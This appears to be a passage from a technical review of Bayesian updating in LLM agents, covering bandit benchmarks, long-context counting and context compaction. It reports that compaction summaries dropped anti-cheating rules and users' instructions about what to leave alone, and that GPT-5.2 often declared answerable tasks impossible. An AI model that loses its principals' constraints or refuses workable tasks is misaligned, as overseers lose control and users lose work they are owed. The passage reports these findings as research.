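Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that coin flips and random numbers are artificial tasks. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Giving the model five of its own independently drawn answers beforehand removed most of the drift. But a stable average is necessary for a martingale, not sufficient, as they acknowledge. Stable beliefs can also be wrong, and the experiment has no external evidence to check the update against.

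### Is a decision-pretrained transformer a posterior sampler?

The case for Bayesian behaviour is stronger for DPT than for a general-purpose LLM, because Lee and colleagues proved that DPT matches posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution perfectly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether this still holds after ordinary training. They trained small, four-layer GPT-2-style transformers on three kinds of bandit.

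| Bandit | Options | Prior over tasks | Rewards | Longest record | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5 | Mean rewards uniform between 0 and 1 | Normal, variance 0.09 | 500 | 80,000 |
| Bernoulli | 5 | Success probabilities uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 | 500 | 80,000 |
| Linear | 10 | Two normally distributed weights | Normal, variance 0.09 | 200 | 800,000 |

They count a model as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule for acting on each hypothesis together reproduce its action probabilities, so a model with the wrong prior can still qualify.

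In one test, Chen and colleagues rewrote the record without changing any option's number of pulls or total reward. Sorting puts the entries in ascending order of reward. Replacement, which they used only for the Gaussian and linear bandits, swaps each option's rewards for their average plus random noise that sums to zero. Both leave the posterior unchanged, so a posterior sampler's action probabilities should stay the same. In each setting, they took 5,000 records and tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. DPT failed every time, on records of 25 to 500 pulls. The largest p-value, the probability of an average change at least that large if the true average were zero, was about 0.0002.

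These failures are partly due to unfamiliar input. A sorted Bernoulli record lists every failure before the first success, which almost never happens in a real run, and the replacement noise is nearly twice as spread out as the training noise. An exact Bayesian who knows the variance would ignore both changes, but an agent will rarely see such records. Sensitivity to order doesn't fully explain the failures, because Chen and colleagues also tested a version of DPT that ignores order by design in the Gaussian bandit, and it still failed every replacement test.

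DPT predicts only actions, so for the other test, the martingale test, Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards and can extend a record themselves. DPT' predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. DPT' failed the test in every setting, and GDPT failed it in all but two.

The result for DPT' is hard to interpret because the best option has a higher average reward than an option picked without knowing which is best. In the Gaussian bandit, before any evidence, the best of the five options has an expected reward of 5/6, while any particular option has 1/2. Even a perfectly trained DPT' would therefore generate rewards that are too high, and its beliefs would drift. GDPT does not have this problem, so its failures are better evidence against Bayesian updating, although each setting used only one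 starting record.

Neither test requires a reference posterior. Chen and colleagues made a direct comparison with Thompson sampling, whose action probabilities come from the exact posterior. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the Gaussian bandit, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but the distance stayed above zero on records collected in advance. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that a model is sampling from the posterior. A departure from the posterior can also have little effect on reward in a short run. If a model wrongly moves 2 per cent of its choices to an option that yields 0.1 less reward, it loses 1 unit of reward over 500 steps and 2,000 over a million.

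The results do not settle whether the gap changes with the amount of context, because a p-value depends on how consistent a difference is as well as on its size. When the models collected their own records, DPT's p-values for sorted Bernoulli records fell from about 10⁻⁷⁹ at 50 pulls to 10⁻¹⁸⁷ at 500, while GDPT's for sorted Gaussian records rose from below 10⁻³⁰⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁰². Truncation cannot have caused the violations, since they appeared even on the shortest records and no record exceeded the training length.

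### Newer language models and the effect of reasoning

For general-purpose LLMs, it matters whether the error lies in the prior or in the update, because evidence corrects a wrong prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes most deviations to poorly calibrated priors, which would be good news for an agent. Suppose a model starts with a Beta(8,2) prior, which favours heads, and the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. After 100 flips it gives heads a probability of 0.30, where a uniform prior would give 0.25. After 1,000 flips the two predictions differ by only 0.005.

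*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) also found errors in the size of the updates. The study showed 100 coin flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and measured the probability they assigned to heads after each partial record. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger ones distinguished the coins better but frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. Some models, mostly small ones, also gave different predictions when the same flips arrived one per turn instead of in a single prompt. The probe yields only a mean, so it cannot show whether the models were appropriately uncertain about that mean.

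The direction of the error also varies between tasks. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's initial belief predicts how its reasoning will change that belief, and treats such predictability as a sign of entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a similar check to models that choose successive experiments and found that they over-reacted to new data instead.

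Most of the coin-flip tests read a model's probabilities directly, without letting it reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared performance with and without reasoning. In their ProteinWorld task, the model must identify one of eight fictional protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt contains the prior, the results and the full probability model linking classes to results. They measure error as the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the model's stated posterior.

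Without reasoning, all five models diverged from the exact posterior after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that support it had a divergence close to zero, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact Bayesian throughout. In a harder version where no formula gives the posterior, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method but made up the simulation's output. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact posterior.

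Failures in a model's immediate predictions therefore do not show that an agent built on it cannot update correctly. But the success on ProteinWorld is narrow, because the task involves little evidence and gives the model every likelihood. In a game of 20 Questions, where the model had to supply its own hypotheses and likelihoods, the best model's beliefs were mostly consistent for only about ten questions. A coding agent isn't given likelihoods either, and its record contains far more than ten observations. The regret theorems require posterior alignment for any dataset in the context, a much stronger condition than success on these tasks.

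### Separating misreading from lost history

An experiment can separate the two errors by computing the exact posterior for a task and record, then measuring a model's beliefs when it reads the full history and when it reads a compressed one. The difference between the exact posterior and the model's full-history beliefs is the misreading error, and the difference between the model's two sets of beliefs is the effect of compression.

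In the earlier record, A had 12 successes in 20 pulls and B had 10 in 20, and B has a 27 per cent chance of being better. Suppose a model puts that chance at 20 per cent when it reads the whole list and at 5 per cent when it reads a summary. Misreading then accounts for 7 points of the error and compression for another 15. A researcher who tested only the summary would attribute all 22 points to compression.

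The errors can also cancel. If the model gives B a probability of 40 per cent from the full list and 30 per cent from the summary, compression has reduced the error from 13 points to 3, perhaps because the summary is easier to read. Researchers should therefore report the direction of each difference and average over many records.

If the summary states counts, an experimenter can also compute the exact posterior from the summary alone. For "A: 12 of 20, B: 10 of 20", the posterior is still 27 per cent, so the summary has lost no evidence about the payouts, and any remaining error comes from how the model reads it. If the summary says "A looks better", the posterior depends on which results would lead the agent to write that, so the experimenter also has to model how the agent summarises.

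The rest of the design can follow Filbry and colleagues, who compare the LLM with two exact Bayesians. The first updates on the experiments the LLM chose, which isolates errors of belief because both use the same evidence. The second chooses its own experiments, which shows how much those errors affect the final result. A bandit version could first give all three conditions identical records to compare beliefs, then let each agent choose its own actions to compare regret. It would need to do this at several record lengths, because the misreading error on a short record may be too low a baseline for a long one. In multi-step games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates agreed less with Bayesian ones as play went on.

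## Do models use all of a long history?

An agent that keeps its full history in the input relies on the model to count every record as Bayes' rule prescribes. Context windows are now long enough to hold the full history in many tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each accept about a million tokens, and nearly all the models tested in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) accept at least 200,000. The limits used to be much tighter. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) studied contextual bandits, in which the reward also depends on features that the agent observes before it chooses. Only 100 to 200 rounds fit into GPT-4's input, and 1,000 to 2,000 into GPT-4o's.

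### Longer inputs with the same evidence

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models used facts at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle. The models it tested are long out of date, but later researchers designed their experiments around this effect.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs hurt performance even when a model can find the facts. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. The facts came first, where models find them most easily. They separately tested whether the models could recite the problems word for word. At the full length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy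 was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions.

Accuracy also fell when the filler was just blank spaces, when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the relevant text, and when the facts stood directly before the question. So neither distraction nor position can explain the whole loss.

The larger commercial models mostly lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and 1 point in multiple choice, and Gemini gained 6 points in mathematics. But Claude 3.5 fell 68 points in multiple choice, to about 15 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so some of its answers may have been missing or unreadable. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and 30,000 tokens is a small part of a current context window.

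### Counting over the whole record

The answer in those problems depends on a few facts, whereas a posterior depends on every result. To learn that A has paid 700 times in 1,000 pulls, a model has to use all 1,000 lines, not just be able to find any one of them. Tests of aggregation are therefore more relevant to Bayesian updating than tests of search.

Oolong is a benchmark of this kind. In its synthetic half, Bertsch and colleagues fill the input with short texts from classification datasets, each with a date and a user ID. They ask, for example, which category is most common or how many texts belong to it. Most models scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens. An easier version prints the correct category beside each text. It is the closest match to a bandit record, which already states each reward, and it raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points in the four models tested. The main difficulty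 was picking out the relevant entries and adding them up.

A model can score low on Oolong even when its counting error would change a posterior only slightly. A numerical answer that is off by k earns 0.75^k of a point, so a model that counts 690 successes instead of 700 gets about 0.06. For a bandit arm pulled 1,000 times, the same mistake moves the estimated success rate by 0.01, which is less than the posterior's standard deviation of 0.014.

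Many of the lost points also come from questions the models did not answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning on 64 per cent of the synthetic questions and returned nothing, as did Gemini 3 Pro on 45 per cent. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible. It attempted 32 per cent of the questions and got 52.8 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17 per cent of all questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37 per cent. These are real failures, since an agent can't skip a step when its record is too long, but a larger output limit or a counting program might fix them.

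GPT-5-nano did better at a high reasoning setting than at a low one on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens, but the setting made little difference on longer inputs. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model with enough room to reason can go through the entries one by one, which becomes impractical when there are too many. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may underestimate what current models can do.

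### Uneven use as weights on the evidence

A simple way to describe imperfect reading is to multiply each record's log-likelihood by a weight:

log posterior(θ) = log prior(θ) + w₁·log p(r₁ | θ) + … + w_n·log p(r_n | θ) + constant.

An exact Bayesian gives every record a weight of 1, and a record that the model ignores has a weight of 0. With 0-or-1 rewards and a uniform prior, the result for each option is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F are the weighted numbers of successes and failures. The formula describes a model's beliefs as an observer could measure them, not the computation inside the network.

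If every weight is 0.1, then 700 successes in 1,000 pulls count as 70 in 100. The effective number of observations is the sum of the weights, here 100. The posterior mean hardly changes, but the standard deviation rises from 0.014 to 0.045. Weights above 1 make the model overconfident. If each result counts three times, three successes in four pulls give Beta(10,4) instead of Beta(4,2).

Weights that favour recent records do more damage. If each record's weight is 0.98 to the power of its age in steps, the weights can't add up to more than 50, however long the history is. In the two-option example, suppose the agent pulls B 100 times with 50 successes, then A 200 times with 140 successes. The exact posteriors are Beta(51,51) for B and Beta(141,61) for A, and the probability that B is better is below one in a thousand. With the decaying weights, A's results count as about 49 pulls and B's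 as less than one. B's posterior is nearly uniform again, and Thompson sampling would pick B with a probability of about 27 per cent.

A greedy agent with the same weights would still choose A, because B's mean is still 0.5. The same misreading can therefore cause far too much exploration under one decision rule and none under another, so we can't infer how an agent reads its history from its choices alone.

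The decaying weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance in recent pulls. If three of A's last ten pulls had succeeded instead of seven, the exact mean would fall from 0.70 to 0.68, while the weighted mean would fall from 0.69 to 0.62.

Ignoring the middle of the record does less harm if the options are evenly mixed through it. A model that ignored the middle half of such a record would have half as many observations of each option, and its posteriors would be about 1.4 times as wide. But if the agent had tried option B only in the middle half, it would lose everything it had learned about B.

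### The same evidence as a list and as a summary

If a model does better with a summary than with a list that contains the same evidence, it probably isn't making full use of the list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their harder problem, the best of five options gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The easier problem has four options, with probabilities of 0.75 for the best and 0.25 for the others. Most runs lasted 100 steps.

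They varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs:

- The options were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The instructions were neutral or suggested exploring.
- The history was a raw list or the per-option summary described earlier.
- The model named one option or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

Over 100 steps, total reward depends too much on luck to separate good agents from bad ones, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a suffix failure, the agent never picks the best option again after some early point, as a greedy agent does when it locks on to a worse one. They usually checked for this in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps choosing all the options about equally often, without using what it has learned.

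The only configuration that avoided both failures on the harder problem was GPT-4 with buttons, a suggestion to explore, the summary, a repeated reminder to reason in writing, and a temperature of 0. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 50 per cent of runs, compared with 48 per cent for a greedy algorithm and 1 per cent for Thompson sampling. When runs with that prompt were extended to 500 steps, GPT-4's rate was above 60 per cent.

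The summary alone did not prevent suffix failures. When the prompt asked for reasoning once instead of repeatedly, GPT-4 still had them in three of ten runs. It had the exact counts in those runs, so misreading a long list can't have caused the failures.

To isolate the effect of the summary, the researchers ran the successful configuration for 200 steps, 40 times with the summary and 40 times with the raw list. Suffix failures occurred in about one run with the summary (3 per cent) and about five with the list (12 per cent). That difference could easily be chance. The median reward was also higher with the list, at 0.65 against 0.54, on a scale where always choosing the best option gives an expected 1. The summary did make GPT-4 choose more like Thompson sampling, but this comparison is weaker evidence against raw histories than the paper's conclusion suggests.

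### BanditBench

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with BanditBench, a set of 16 ordinary bandit problems and two contextual ones. The ordinary problems have 5 or 20 options, binary or continuous rewards, and small or large differences between the options. In the contextual problems, the agent receives a user's tastes as a list of numbers and recommends one of 10 or 30 films.

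They compared the raw list, the summary, and algorithm-guided support, which gives each option's estimated reward and exploration bonus. With this support, the model only has to add the two numbers and pick the option with the highest total. The table gives win rates, the percentage of comparisons with other agents in which an agent's reward was significantly higher over 30 runs.

| Model and task | Raw list | Summary | Algorithm-guided | Standard algorithm |
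|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, ordinary | 7.6 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-9B, ordinary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary | 27.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary | 45.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, contextual | 0.0 | – | 46.4 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, contextual | 7.1 | – | 64.3 | 96.4 |

The two Gemini models did better with processed histories, especially in the contextual problems, where reading the raw list properly means doing a regression. The small Gemma models gained little or got worse. No model came near the standard algorithm, although a model could have matched it by adding two numbers for each option. In the problems with 0-or-1 rewards, Gemini 1.5 Flash with algorithm-guided support had picked the best option 14.4 per cent of the time after 100 steps and 16.8 per cent after 1,000. The standard algorithm's share rose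 from 32.7 to 65.0 per cent. Much of the gap therefore comes from the model's decision rule rather than from how it reads its history.

Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the inputs. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash to predict the standard algorithm's choices in recorded runs. On ordinary bandits, the model trained and tested on raw lists had a win rate of 65.6 per cent, higher than any model that was not fine-tuned. With processed histories the rate was only 28.3 per cent, though the paper calls this input algorithm-guided in one place and a summary in another. On contextual bandits, the win rate was 28.6 per cent with raw lists and 89.3 per cent with algorithm-guided histories. A model can learn to use a raw list well when it needs only simple counts, but it did not learn the regression needed for contextual bandits equally well.

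The fitted regret curves show a similar pattern. The small Gemma models had nearly linear regret with almost every method. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to sublinear regret with a summary or algorithm-guided support, and the fine-tuned Flash reached it. The full formula also includes a term (ln T)^α with an adjustable exponent. For α = 6, this term grows almost fivefold between steps 200 and 1,000, about as much as a linear term, so a small linear term in a fit of this length is weak evidence about much longer runs.

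### What still holds for newer models

Newer models read simple records much better than older ones. Harris and Slivkins removed exploration from the task by giving each model a finished record of five options with equal numbers of pulls and asking for the one with the highest average. GPT-4 got worse as the record grew, which may partly explain the earlier failures with raw lists. GPT-5-mini was right every time, at every record length and gap they tried. The test requires comparing averages accurately but not judging how uncertain they are, so it does not show that GPT-5-mini holds the right posterior.

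Contextual records are even harder for models to use. GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, even in a text-based task where the rewards were not linear and the regression was right only about 70 per cent of the time. In a numerical task with two options and two features, GPT-4 with a Python interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without one. The experiment with the interpreter cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it.

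A summary can help even when the history is short. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), which tests whether the names of options bias a model's choices, also compares full and summarised histories for Qwen3-32B after nine turns. In a farming scenario where the names were meaningless codes, the summary lowered regret from 0.38 to 0.15 and raised the average number of options tried from two to three. Nine lines of text fit easily in any current context window, so length can't explain the difference. The summary may help by making it easier for the model to see which options it hasn't tried.

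In longer tasks, *Failing to Explore* (2026) replaces the accumulated history with a summary at regular intervals and reports that this can widen the search and reduce early commitment to poor solutions. The summaries leave out little that matters. In a tree-search task, the summary contains every earlier query and lists both explored and unexplored points, so the model doesn't have to work out the unexplored ones from the full record.

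Reasoning also improves exploration, though less so in complicated tasks. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people with o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. With two options, fixed average rewards and ten rounds, the reasoning models sought out uncertain options about as much as people did. Another task had four options, 300 rounds and average rewards that drifted. An exact Bayesian would also give old results less weight in this task, so the model has to choose suitable weights rather than set them all to 1. The models explored less effectively than people did, although their regret was similar in some conditions.

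The problem persists in scientific tasks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports that reasoning models mention exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but that a stated intention to explore had no measurable correlation with how novel or rare the chosen experiments were. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The models seem ready to explore but unable to identify from the raw record where they are most uncertain.

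### Evidence in favour of the full history

Supporters of the full-history view can point out that most of the failures above involve weak models, missing answers or poor decision rules. GPT-5-mini's perfect score shows that a list of rewards is no longer inherently hard to read. In BanditBench, fine-tuning on raw lists gave the best result on ordinary bandits.

Keeping the full history also means an agent doesn't have to guess what will matter. The second half of Oolong uses transcripts of a role-playing game and asks about dice rolls and spells across whole episodes. Bertsch and colleagues compared GPT-5 reading the full transcript with a GPT-5 agent that could search it and run code in up to five steps. The search agent scored 16 points lower on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) and 18 points lower on two (about 110,000 tokens). A better search method might close this gap, but the result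 shows that a model can get more from a long text than from the pieces a simple search finds.

Many-shot prompting, which fills the input with many solved examples, is another argument for long inputs. If accuracy keeps rising as examples are added, the model must be giving the later ones some weight. It may not be giving them full weight, because accuracy would also rise if each example counted for only a tenth of what it should. A Thompson-sampling agent that underweighted its observations this much would have posteriors about three times too wide.

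An agent that keeps the full record can also use a program to compute exact counts from it. The agent then has both the full history and a sufficient statistic, and the model doesn't have to read every line. This works well for rewards in a fixed format, but a program can't easily count how often a customer sounded annoyed.

### Measuring the effective number of observations

To settle the question, researchers would have to directly measure how much weight a model gives to each past observation, at record lengths up to the full window. They could give a model a record of 700 successes in 1,000 pulls of A, ask for the probability that the next pull succeeds, then add ten successes at the end and ask again. An exact Bayesian's prediction rises by about 0.003. If the weight on each pull decays by 2 per cent per step, the prediction rises by about 0.05. The size of the rise therefore shows how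 much of the earlier evidence the model is effectively using.

Inserting the ten successes at the beginning or in the middle would show how the weights depend on position. The prompt would have to state that the payout probabilities never change, since otherwise it could be reasonable to discount old results. It would also help to ask the model how likely B is to be better than A, because two models can give the same average prediction but differ in their uncertainty. Each record needs a control in which the model receives only the counts, so that errors in the model's arithmetic or its prior are not mistaken for errors in reading the record.

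The researchers could then plot the effective number of observations against the actual number, for 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more pulls, both with and without written reasoning. Exact updating gives a straight line with a slope of 1. If a model's line levels off at 500, a window that holds 50,000 pulls makes its agent no more certain about A than one that holds 500.

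## Do written summaries keep what later decisions need?

After an agent compacts its history, it chooses its next actions based on a summary it wrote before knowing what those actions would require. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi and colleagues work out mathematically how long a summary must be to answer a given set of later questions.

### Selecting items and generating text

They model a single compaction as a game in three stages. An adversary, who stands for the agent's future needs, first fixes the items in the history, such as error messages, design decisions or instructions. The agent then decides what to keep within a budget of B bits. A query arrives only after that decision, and the agent scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well it answers from what it kept.

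In the selection game, the agent keeps some of the items unchanged and drops the rest. In the generation game, it may write any message of at most B bits. A condenser function turns the history into the message, and an interpreter function answers the query from the message alone. When an LLM summarises its own history, the condenser is the call that writes the summary and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

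Tirmazi and colleagues classify existing systems by the game they play:

| System | Method | Unit of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Gemini CLI | Generation | – |
| Claude Code, OpenCode | Selection first, then generation | Tool result |
| OpenAI Assistants API, LangChain's message trimmer | Selection | Message |
| Aider's map of a code repository | Selection | Code symbol |
| LLMLingua, Selective Context | Selection | Token |

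### Summaries as one-way messages

In a one-way communication problem, Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his question, and Bob has to answer from the message. The one-way communication complexity at error ε is the length of the shortest message that keeps the error at or below ε.

The generation game is equivalent to the summary problem. Alice's strategy maps data to a message, so it is a condenser, and Bob's maps a message and a question to an answer, so it is an interpreter. Every summariser with a budget of B bits is therefore a protocol with B-bit messages and the same error on every input, and vice versa. If the strategies use randomness, this holds for each outcome of the random draws and so on average. This means the smallest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message, so agent designers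 can use the message lengths that computer scientists have already worked out for many kinds of question.

Suppose an agent has recorded the 300 software packages that a project depends on, each with a 40-bit identifier. The user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could consist of any single package, so a summary that always gives the right answer must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole set of 300. That requires at least 300 × log₂(2⁴⁰/300) bits, or about 9,500, while the plain list takes only 12,000.

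A lower bound of this kind holds for every model, however capable. An upper bound is less useful in practice because it shows only that an adequate summary exists, not that an LLM could write or read it.

Writing a new summary can take much less space than selecting items from the history to keep. Suppose a history contains an unknown subset of n possible items, each taking log₂ n bits to store, and a later query asks for the whole subset. A written summary can use one bit per possible item, 1 for present and 0 for absent, for a total of n bits. An agent that can only keep items from its history needs a different selection for each of the 2ⁿ possible histories. Only 2ⁿ selections exist, so it must use all of them, including the one that keeps every item and takes n·log₂ n bits. With 1,024 possible items, selection takes 10,240 bits in the worst case, while the written summary takes 1,024.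 If the history contains only 20 of the items, selection can take 200 bits.

### A small Bloom filter

A membership query checks whether an item is in a recorded set. A Bloom filter can answer such queries while storing very little data. It never misses a recorded item, but it sometimes accepts one that is not in the set.

Suppose an agent has checked three files and has 12 bits, all 0, to record which ones. Two fixed hash functions map any file name to two random-looking bit positions. The agent sets bits 2 and 7 to 1 for parser.py, bits 4 and 7 for lexer.py, and bits 9 and 11 for cli.py. To find out later whether it has checked a file, it looks at that file's two bits. For utils.py these are bits 3 and 9, and bit 3 is still 0, so the agent has not checked it. For setup.py they are bits 4 and 9, which are both 1, so the agent would wrongly conclude that it has checked setup.py.

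Five of the 12 bits are 1, so a new name passes by accident with probability (5/12)², or about 17 per cent. Storing the three names as plain text would take 184 bits. For N items and a false-positive rate of ε, a Bloom filter needs about 1.44·N·log₂(1/ε) bits. Any method that has the same false-positive rate and never misses a recorded item needs at least N·log₂(1/ε) bits in the worst case, so the filter is close to the smallest possible summary for this kind of query.

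### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used this known optimum to test a deployed product, the compaction endpoint of Anthropic's Claude API, with the model Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context. In the compaction prompt, they explained that later queries would only be about whether a given address was on the list, and that the summary could use any representation. They then asked the model 200 questions, half of them about listed addresses, giving it only the summary each time. They ran the whole test three times with different samples.

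The error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The summaries described the general character of the list, such as fake bank pages and sites about Canadian hockey, and stated that an exact record was impossible. In one run the model answered "no" to almost everything and missed 97 per cent of the listed addresses. In a control test with the full list left in the context, the error rate on the same questions was 2 per cent, so the compaction caused the failure, not poor reading of a long input.

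The summaries were also very short, at about 14,000 bits (1,800 characters), or less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size answers about 32 per cent of these queries wrongly, and the best possible method without false negatives about 26 per cent. Roughly half of the error was therefore unavoidable at that length. With 10 bits per address, or about 19 kilobytes, a Bloom filter would answer 0.4 per cent wrongly. It is an open question whether an LLM could decode such a filter from its context, but the agent could also have a tool handle the filter.

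The result applies only partly to beliefs about an environment. A list of addresses is hard to compress because one entry reveals little about the next, whereas 15,000 pulls of two options can be summarized in four numbers. The test is more relevant when an agent has to remember something like a list, such as which files it has checked or which explanations it has ruled out. Tirmazi and colleagues stress that the test covers only one endpoint, one model and one kind of query.

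### One summary and several decisions

The same theorem applies to posteriors if the query is a decision and the score is its expected reward. Suppose a support agent has tried two repairs on 100 customers each, half with new routers and half with old ones:

| | New routers | Old routers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Repair B | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

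The agent writes down "A: 60 of 100, B: 50 of 100", which is enough to choose a repair for a customer whose router is unknown. The next customer has an old router, for which B works twice as often as A, but the summary would lead the agent to choose A. The agent needed eight numbers instead of four, and it could have kept them if it had known that the router's age would matter. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer, and no assumption about how they combine, a complete table would have about four million counts, making it far longer than the raw record of 200 repairs.

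The theorem doesn't fully cover an agent in a loop, because it assumes that the query does not depend on the message. An agent's message is its summary, which it reads to decide what to do next. The problem is at least as hard when an adversary can see the message before choosing the query, so worst-case lower bounds still apply, but a summary that meets them may no longer be good enough.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, survey about seventy methods for compressing what a model remembers, from deleting stored attention data to summarising an agent's history. They identify a common weakness: most methods choose what to discard before the query arrives, using signals such as attention, recency or a model's judgment of importance, and cannot recover what they discarded. They also give a lower bound on the error for a summary of B bits,

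P(error) ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers),

where H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer Y once the query Q is known. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely values and the summary holds 4 bits, the error is at least 50 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, however, H(Y|Q) is at most 1 and the bound is never above zero, so it gives no information about the web-address test.

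Colaco and Lahjouji put the number of extra bits a summary needs when the query is unknown at H(Q), the number of bits needed to identify the query. This can be far too low. For 15,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, identifying one takes about 14 bits, but a summary that can answer a question about any of them without error needs 15,000. The communication bounds correctly account for these extra bits.

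### What repeated compaction does

A single compaction is the most favourable case, because each later one summarises text that has already lost information. No theory yet describes how the error grows with the number of compactions. In a small experiment, Colaco and Lahjouji had Qwen2.5-1.5B read a document containing twelve facts in chunks. When each summary replaced the previous text, the model recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it kept all the chunks in an archive and retrieved the relevant one, it recalled about 95 per cent. However, the model is very small, and questions about single facts are easy to answer by retrieval. The results also don't establish the paper's prediction that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions.

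Much stronger models lose instructions in a similar way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour and included three rules against cheating in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6 per cent of the users' instructions about what to build, but about 36 per cent of those about how to work or what to leave alone.

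Summarising can make an agent less reliable even when it can look up most information again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office applications. With the full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.4 per cent of the test tasks in both of two runs and 94.0 per cent in at least one. With a 4,096-token window and a standard summarising prompt, these figures fell to 59.5 and 83.3 per cent, so the share of tasks solved in only one run rose from about 17 to 24 per cent.

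Min and colleagues tested how compaction changes an agent's behaviour by sampling its next action at the same point under different contexts and measuring how far the action probabilities were from those under the full history. The distance was 0.149 when the context held the old summary and the raw text of the newest stretch of history, 0.233 when a new summary covered that stretch instead, and 0.289 when they left the stretch out. By this measure, the new summary kept about 40 per cent of the raw text's effect. They also restarted the agent from 590 compaction points, three or five times with the raw text and the same number of times with the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls.

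An agent can repeat work even when its summary still contains the information it needs. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, most models kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values after each rewrite of their memory, but some kept checking values that were still there. With one compacting agent, 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls, while none did without compaction. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect from compressing a model's stored attention data instead of its text. Accuracy held up, but the share of searches that were near-duplicates rose from 11.7 per cent to as much as 21.3 per cent.

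Min and colleagues then improved the summarising prompt by showing a model pairs of better and worse summaries, ranked by the blocked and repeated actions that followed. With MiniMax-M3, the new prompt raised average success from 71.4 to 77.1 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent using the full history. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, average success was 84.5 per cent using the same prompt, slightly higher than the 82.7 per cent using the full history. Poor summarising instructions therefore cause some of the loss in success when summaries replace the full history.

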